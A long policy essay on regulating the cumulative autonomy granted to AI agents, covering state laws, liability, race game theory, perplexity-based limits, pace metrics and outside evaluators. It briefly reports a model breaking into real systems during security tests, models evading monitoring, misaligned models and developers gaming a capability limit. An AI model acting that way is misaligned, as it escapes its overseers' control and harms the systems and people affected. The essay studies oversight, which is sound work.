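The amendment requires only re-baselining. A third sentence could add a sunset, under which each permission would lapse after a year unless a senior employee renewed it in writing. A cap would be much harder to draft because the state would have to choose a unit and a number.

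New York's regulator could probably take the first step, asking for a yearly list of permissions, without an amendment. The RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It is less clear whether the regulator could also compel a company to judge those permissions as a whole, and a cap would almost certainly go beyond a power to require reports.

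### Congress and the states

On September 29, the day six companies signed the White House Accord, opponents in Washington blocked a bill for mandatory reviews. Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead in resisting regulation. Stanton also reports that Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

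Even if Congress were willing to legislate, it would have to take the steps in the right order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because it lists obligations without stating their prerequisites. To cap autonomy, the government would likewise need an agreed unit for measuring it before setting a limit, and trained staff before checking whether companies complied. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that seems best placed to do this work.

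The states face a different threat, preemption, in which Congress passes a law that overrides theirs. Under its own terms, SB 53 won't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In 2025 some legislators tried to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules, and Amodei publicly opposed them. In his November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety, but he would accept preemption on more ordinary subjects, such as labels on AI-generated content.

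There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. If three states defined a permission differently, a developer would have to count its agents' autonomy in three ways, and might spend more effort on counting than on the review. But a weak federal law that broadly preempted state laws could end Illinois's audits before the first one took place, leaving the country with less oversight than it has now.

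SB 315 offers a compromise by letting developers comply with federal rules instead of Illinois's own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. Congress could do the same for autonomy reviews, excusing developers from state reviews once a federal review was equally strict. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a similar view of state and federal law when he signed SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

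### Liability as an alternative

Instead of requiring reviews, governments could let developers decide how much autonomy to grant and make them pay for the harm that results. California is now testing something like this with the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

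Liability has the advantage that nobody needs to set a cap. Suppose a serious unsupervised error would cause $500 million of damage. A permission that adds 0.8 percentage points to its yearly probability then has an expected cost of $4 million a year, and a developer that had to pay in full would grant the permission only if it was worth more than that. Its rivals would face the same calculation, so they would gain less by being reckless. Together, the twelve permissions would have an expected cost of $48 million a year, which might persuade a company to examine the total even if no law required it.

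But developers may not expect to pay for all the harm they cause. If victims usually recovered a quarter of their losses, the same permission would appear to cost the developer only $1 million. Some victims can't prove which company's agent harmed them, and the largest disasters could cost more than the company owns. Lawsuits also come after the damage, which a review might have prevented.

Liability could even discourage reviews. A developer that listed its agents' permissions, judged the total dangerous and carried on would have created strong evidence for a future plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to write the list. A legal duty to review would remove that option and make it harder for a company that hadn't done a review to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

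For these reasons, regulation and liability work better together. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that regulation should neither replace nor weaken existing liability, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz also considers liability vital but thinks the incentives are too poorly aligned for it to be enough on its own. The duties in the state laws add to those in other laws, so a developer that passed its audit in Illinois could still be liable for an accident.

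### Objections to a legal requirement

Legislators can sometimes move quickly, though many people doubt that they can keep up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In Illinois, however, a senator filed the first amendment to SB 315 on May 11, and both houses had passed the bill by May 29, with votes of 52–5 and 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

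The governor signed the bill in July 2026, but audits don't begin until 2028, about 18 months later. If capabilities keep advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, that period will contain about three years of progress at the old rate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the safety community needs the time to build auditing expertise. A duty to list permissions needs much less preparation and could start earlier. Legislators could also write the duty into law and let a regulator update the unit, so that a new kind of agent would not require a new act.

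A legal review might also become a routine form that companies complete and nobody uses. The current laws are open to this criticism because they rely heavily on disclosure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch", after Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The proposed amendment is harder to satisfy with a formality, because the developer must state whether it would approve the total as one change. All three state laws prohibit materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so investigators could compare its answer with what staff had written internally. But the laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that sincerely judged a dangerous total acceptable would break no rule.

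Regulation often favours large companies, which can spread its cost over more revenue. If a yearly review cost $5 million, a developer earning $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while one earning $10 billion would spend only 0.05%. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies from most duties, and a company with fewer agents would have fewer permissions to review. But an exempt developer could give its agents dangerous freedom without any review. California's legislators recognised in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

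Developers abroad are a more serious difficulty. The RAISE Act does cover models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a large foreign developer that sells there has the same duties as an American one. But New York would struggle to find out what that company's internal agents were doing in another country, and those are the agents that speed up its research.

Stanton reports that Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with measures that slow China down. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, protect model weights, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. This could allow some caution at home, but the United States would have to enforce the controls for years. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests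 that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement.

As with a voluntary agreement, fear of foreign rivals is a much better reason to reject a strict cap on research agents than to reject a yearly review. Legislators could start with the review and use several years of results to decide whether a cap would do more good than harm. By then, however, the permissions they wanted to limit might be hard to withdraw.

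## What a review costs a developer that rivals do not match

Supporters of the different approaches disagree about how much a developer would lose by reviewing its agents' autonomy while its rivals carried on as before. The developer can act alone if the loss is small, but needs an agreement or a law if it is large.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt cumulative autonomy reviews, with illustrative scores for how good each outcome is for the company. If both review, each gets 8, because both avoid some costly accidents and neither falls behind the other. If neither reviews, each gets 5. If only one reviews, it gets 3 and its rival gets 9, because the rival ships features sooner and takes some of the other's customers.

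| | B reviews | B doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 9 |
| A doesn't review | A gets 9, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Developer A does better without a review whatever B does, because it gets 9 instead of 8 if B holds a review and 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both skip the review and get 5, although both would have preferred 8.

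Suppose the developer that ships alone gets 7 instead of 9, because accident victims can sue it or some customers stop trusting it. A now prefers to review if B does, but still prefers not to if B doesn't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side cooperates if it expects the other to. With these scores, A should review only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

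Finally, suppose the review also becomes less burdensome, so that a developer reviewing alone gets 6 instead of 3. A then prefers to review even if B never does.

| Scores | If the rival reviews | If the rival doesn't | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone shipper 9, lone reviewer 3 | Don't review (9 beats 8) | Don't review (5 beats 3) | Neither reviews |
| Lone shipper 7, lone reviewer 3 | Review (8 beats 7) | Don't review (5 beats 3) | Both or neither |
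| Lone shipper 7, lone reviewer 6 | Review (8 beats 7) | Review (6 beats 5) | Both review |
| Lone shipper 9, lone reviewer 6 | Don't review (9 beats 8) | Review (6 beats 5) | One reviews |

The last row shows that a cheaper review is not enough if a developer still gets 9 by shipping alone, because each developer would then prefer that the other do the review.

Liability may give developers a stronger reason to review than the table shows, because a developer without reviews has to pay for its accidents whatever its rival does. If liability took 2 points from every developer that doesn't review, the 9 would fall to 7 and the 5 to 3. A developer would then never do worse by reviewing, even if its rival didn't review.

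Some developers would still refuse to review after both changes. Karnofsky suggested that a company that is behind might prefer a race. If such a company values mutual reviews at 4 instead of 8, it won't review even when its rival does, because shipping alone is still worth 7 to it.

### What formal models of the race add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse the same kind of game with letters instead of numbers. Companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another to do so, gain more from shared caution (a higher 8 in the first table), lose less when a rival doesn't reciprocate (a higher 3), gain less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower 9), and suffer more when nobody is careful (a lower 5).

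Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. As a worst case, they assume that companies care only about profit. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that it may not, since a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

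They also note that rivals usually meet more than once, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two developers play the first game repeatedly, and each stops reviewing for good once it discovers that the other has stopped. A developer that secretly skips its reviews gains 1 point a round until its rival finds out, then loses 3 points every round after that. If it values each round at three-quarters of the one before, cheating leaves it worse off when the rival responds within four rounds, but better off when the response takes five.

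*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect in a fuller model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the firms can hide new capabilities until release, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A firm can hide the permissions it gives its internal agents at least as easily.

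Their main result resembles the first three rows of the second table. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by not racing. Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour restraint. However, the model assumes that a disaster destroys both firms' profits. An agent that deletes one customer's files would mainly hurt the firm that released it, so this result applies better to permissions that could lead to a catastrophe.

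Some scholars of international competition also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argue that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They reason that a race raises every state's risk of war and loss of control, so each should prefer mutual restraint.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older, more pessimistic model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the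 enmity between teams.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of n teams chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With µ = 1, two teams that hate to lose (e = 1) choose s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The authors' formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
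|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More rivals and more hostility between them usually increase the danger. Information about rivals' progress increases it too, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

That seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who recommend transparency about internal capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race with a finish line, in which teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to a rival's choice. Their model fits one decisive breakthrough better than it fits companies that release new models every few months. For autonomy reviews, a developer may not have to choose between the two conclusions. It could publish a list of permissions, which would show rivals how much it was restricting its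 AI without telling them much about how capable its next model was.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what one developer would achieve by slowing down alone. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among research, safety work and customers. When they race, each uses half of it for research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 6%. If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

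It is mildly encouraging that the rivals slow down at all, since people often fear they will speed up. But in the same model, they may speed up in response to a little restraint if the prize for winning is small compared with the rest of each company's value.

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the results depend heavily on how much arriving first is worth. If the contest were half as decisive, the racing labs would use only about 8% of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

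Another of Gan's calculations suggests a risk in reviews that improve safety without limiting autonomy. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by speeding up, so the chance would fall only to 66%. A developer might likewise respond to a reassuring review by granting the next permissions sooner.

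These models assume that companies calculate their interests well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

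The players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after an opponent had chosen it. The researchers found these last two patterns in exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses had failed, and company boards may not behave like players in an experiment. But if developers react similarly, a company that fell behind because of its own cap would be tempted to abandon the cap, even if the danger that justified it was as great as ever.

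### What each mechanism costs

Of the three mechanisms, re-baselining would probably set back a developer acting alone the least, and a sunset on a popular feature the most. This is an inference from what each mechanism requires, since the models above address research speed and safety effort in general rather than these mechanisms.

Consider a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue. All the figures in this example are invented:

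- It assigns 20 people to re-baselining at $500,000 each, which costs $10 million a year.
- Its autonomy cap delays by three months a feature that would have earned $400 million a year, so it loses $100 million.
- Its sunset removes a feature that matters to customers who pay $2 billion a year. If a tenth of that business leaves, the developer loses $200 million a year.

The ranking of the penalties matters more than their amounts. Customers don't notice an audit, and they have never had the feature that a cap delays. A sunset removes a feature on a fixed date, however popular it is, and a rival that still offers the feature can advertise it the same day. Much of what the reviewing developer loses goes to its competitor, so the size of the penalty affects both sides of the game.

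| Mechanism adopted alone | Developer's score | Rival's score | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-baselining | 6 | 7 | Adopt it whatever the rival does |
| Autonomy cap | 4 | 7 | Adopt it if the rival is more than 50% likely to |
| Sunset on a popular feature | 3 | 9 | Don't adopt it without an agreement or a law |

The table again uses scores of 8 if both developers adopt the mechanism and 5 if neither does.

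Re-baselining is cheap only while the reviewers are satisfied. If they decide that the developer in the earlier illustration should never have accepted 9.6 points of added risk, the developer may have to withdraw half of its permissions at once, which could cost more than letting them expire one by one. A developer can therefore adopt the review alone without knowing whether it can afford to act on the findings.

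A sunset, however, can do a developer little harm if the permission applies only to internal agents or if few customers use it. The developer can also have the agent ask for approval once a permission expires, so that it still does the job after the customer clicks a button. Customers who let an agent run overnight would be annoyed, but many others would hardly notice.

The most important exception is a cap on the agents that do a developer's own research, which could hurt the developer more than retiring any product. In Gan's model, each month of delay lowers a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize against each rival by about 7%. A lab that is level with two rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning. A week's delay lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point, and a month's delay lowers it by about 1.6 points. Halving the computing power the lab uses for research would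 delay it by about four months and reduce its chance to 27%.

Nobody knows how much an autonomy cap would delay research, and a cap doesn't halve a developer's computing power. But if agents do a quarter of the work, as at Anthropic, a strict cap could plausibly delay research by months, while a review delays it by days. The ranking therefore holds for features that developers sell, but is much less reliable for the permissions they give their own research agents.

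### How close the leading developers are

A delay is riskier for a lone developer when its rivals are close behind, as they are in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57, and Google's best listed model with 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) showed at least three newer models ahead of Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic kept first place only because it had released one of them, Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists its score as 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is about three points behind it.

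Developers release models often enough that a delay of a few weeks matters. Anthropic's Fable 5 took the top place on June 9. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the company had a successor ready by September 1, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic therefore replaced its best model after about twelve weeks or less. At that rate, a half-yearly autonomy review would cover two or three generations of models, and a review that delayed a release by one week would take up about a twelfth of the cycle.

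Leads have become shorter too. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models competition between countries. In its model, a leading country can pause alone for up to 12 months before its follower overtakes it, and that pause reduces the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A company with a lead of three months or less has far less time to pause, but still plenty for an audit.

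### Would customers leave?

Customers have good alternatives. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much and scores 57. The alternatives can also improve quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the price of near-best performance fell by a factor of two to three in about a week in July. GPT-5.6 Sol then came within one point of Fable 5 at $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

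Open-weight models are a weaker alternative to the most capable models. When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of its index in October, the gap between open-weight models and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI estimates that they have been about four months behind on average since January.

However, customers consider more than a model's ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on their own test of 206 professional tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that as the best models have converged, competition has shifted towards cost, reliability and usefulness. Autonomy reviews could make a developer's agents more reliable by preventing accidents, but less useful if the agents keep stopping for approval.

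Easy switching lets customers leave as soon as a feature disappears, but it also lets them return as soon as the feature comes back. A developer is likely to suffer lasting damage only if customers rebuild their own software around a rival's agent in the meantime, which is more likely during a six-month gap than a two-week one.

Two episodes in 2026 give a rough idea of what happens when a product is late or missing, although neither involved an autonomy review. Google had promised its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but still hadn't released it by early September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model had slipped to tenth on the Intelligence Index. Meta's chief AI officer mocked the company by posting "gemini who?". On September 30, Artificial Analysis announced that Gemini 4 Argon had returned Google to the top three labs.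 The delay of at least two months hurt Google's standing but did not stop it from catching up. A smaller company without Google's enormous resources might not have recovered as quickly.

The other episode was a complete withdrawal. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users the order covered, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It suspended both models, then restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1 (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). In mid-July Fable 5 still ranked first on the Intelligence Index, though its lead had shrunk from four points to one because rivals had released better models.

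Losing the best available model for nearly three weeks disrupts customers much more than losing one feature, so this is some evidence that a withdrawal need not be ruinous. It is still weak evidence about a sunset, because customers could blame the government for the suspension but would blame the developer for a feature it chose to remove. An index score also measures how good a model is, not how many customers left or came back.

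Neither episode produced a public count of lost customers, but a developer could estimate how many it would lose before it promised a sunset. It could let a permission lapse for a randomly chosen 5% of customers, so that their agents asked for approval again, and compare cancellations over three months. If 2.5% of that group left, compared with 2% of everyone else, a full sunset would lose the developer about an extra 0.5% of its customers in that period. The true figure would probably be higher, because rivals would advertise more heavily against a developer that had removed the feature for everyone than against one running a small trial.

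## Whether outsiders can check that a review was done and obeyed

A developer that will review its agents' permissions only if its rivals do the same needs a way to find out quickly whether they do. In the repeated game described earlier, a developer that secretly skipped its reviews ended up worse off if its rival responded within four rounds. If developers hold reviews every quarter, four rounds take a year, so a yearly outside check would be barely frequent enough.

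Outsiders can learn from documents that a review took place, but they need access to the systems the agents run on to learn whether the agents then stayed within the limits the review set.

| Mechanism | What outsiders need to see | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Re-baselining | The baseline date, a description of what agents could do then, every permission granted since, and the reviewers' verdict | Choose a later baseline, or leave permissions off the list |
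| Autonomy cap | The unit, the score for each permission, and the total | Score permissions low, or count several as one |
| Feature sunset | Every expiry date, which permissions lapsed and which ones staff renewed, and a test showing that agents can no longer use the lapsed ones | Let a permission lapse, then grant it again under another name |

Customers can check that a sunset on a product feature took effect, because their agents start asking for approval again, but they can't see what a developer lets its own research agents do. An auditor with access to the logs could pick agents' actions at random and check which listed permission covers each one. If 5% of actions relied on unlisted permissions, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one such action (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

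Outsiders can use logs to check a review only if the logs are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had good reason to search thoroughly the first time, but staff noticed the missing set only in August, while they were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

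### The yardstick that OpenAI proposes

Developers could check on one another more easily if they all reported the same number. In its proposal for shared limits, OpenAI suggests perplexity. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word fragment in a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it carries the same information, and lower is better for both.

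The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict an enormous amount of data. He therefore thinks progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and wants developers to compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees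 that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare, they aren't tied to tests that a developer can act on, they don't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The first problem arises because each developer measures loss on its own data. OpenAI uses internal code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own codebase. Outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a test set for all developers, so this problem looks solvable.

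### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he raises three objections to using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index combines many benchmarks into one score and can place models on the same scale even if they took different tests. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*:

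| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. Similarly, loss hardly changed between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the score rose from 130 to 140. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that capability comes from more pretraining.

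Kaplan also thinks developers could get around the limit at almost no cost, by changing their training so that loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick or a real improvement.

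Kaplan expects that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still gained capability 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading developers, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

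Halving the speed would still have a large effect, and Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its gaps. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki doesn't name one. Checking even a single number would therefore require outsiders with deep access to the company.

### Why capability doesn't show autonomy

Suppose the developer in the earlier illustration uses the same model from January to December. The model's perplexity and capability score stay the same all year, while its twelve permissions raise the added risk from 0.8 points to 9.6. A limit on capability would treat this developer the same as a rival whose model has the same scores but still needs people to approve every action.

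Capability affects how dangerous a permission is. When a developer puts a better model behind an existing agent, the new model may keep all the old one's permissions without anyone deciding that it should. Reviewers could record the model's capability score when they grant each permission, and reconsider the permission once the score has risen by an agreed amount. The capability index would be more useful for this than perplexity because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning.

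Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evasion matters a great deal for autonomy because developers often grant permissions on the assumption that they would notice misuse. Lorica likewise thinks AI's share of the work of building new models, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

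### Anthropic's measures of pace

The three measures that Anthropic published in September come closer to measuring autonomy. They cover how much of its AI research AI carries out, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. In May, Anthropic's research agenda (Anthropic, 2026) still listed how to measure the overall speed of AI research as an open question, so shared measures can develop quickly when a company wants them.

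| Measure | What it shows about autonomy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led research | How much work agents direct themselves | Permissions that agents have but seldom use |
| Oversight of agents | Whether people can see what agents do and stop them | Whether the company should have allowed that kind of action at all |
| Computing power | How much of the company's effort goes into research | Whether a person or an agent decided how to use it |

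The measure of oversight is the most useful for an autonomy review, but a rival would have to trust the developer's own logs. Computing power is the easiest to check but the least informative about autonomy. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and thinks it could be important in any future pacing effort.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) examines how such a check might work. Each company would keep a database of everything it runs on its chips, recording the type of work, the user, the model, the data and the hours of chip time. It would then classify each entry as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it.

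Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If a record of permissions were equally accurate, a developer that reported 5 points of added risk might actually have 5.3, which seems tolerable. They also think an auditor could use their database to verify a delay before a new model starts work inside the company, like Anthropic's 14-day wait. The auditor would look for entries in which the model did research before the wait was over.

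Measuring computing power can also mislead outsiders. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A developer could cut the share of its computing power used for research and still advance quickly if its agents kept finding better methods.

Some of this information is too sensitive to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how much of AI research has been automated, acknowledges that companies may be willing to share some figures only with governments or outside auditors.

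### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei called embedding evaluators in the company the key step in making any commitment on pacing verifiable. They would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

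An evaluator with continuing access can check an autonomy review more directly than an auditor who visits once a year. The evaluator can keep a copy of the baseline when the company sets it, which makes the baseline hard to replace later. When a permission expires, the evaluator can ask an agent to use it the next morning and see whether the system refuses. An auditor who arrives months later has to reconstruct all this from records that the company chose to keep.

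Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic invites its evaluators and so sets the terms on which they publish, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent report to a regulator that already has power over the bank. Using several organisations helps, since the company can't rely on a single friendly assessor, but all of them would still depend on Anthropic for access.

The company has worked with embedded evaluators since September, and METR published two assessments of the company in the autumn. The assessments had different terms, so they give some idea of what outsiders can learn under each arrangement.

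### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report.

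METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters for permissions because limited capability becomes a weaker reason for trust with each new model.

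METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but didn't alter its conclusions. It had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and it expected different terms in future.

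Anthropic left some examples out of the public Risk Report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this from METR's review but still couldn't see the examples.

A company can also leave things out because it doesn't know about them. The commentary notes that in the August report Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier, in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks.

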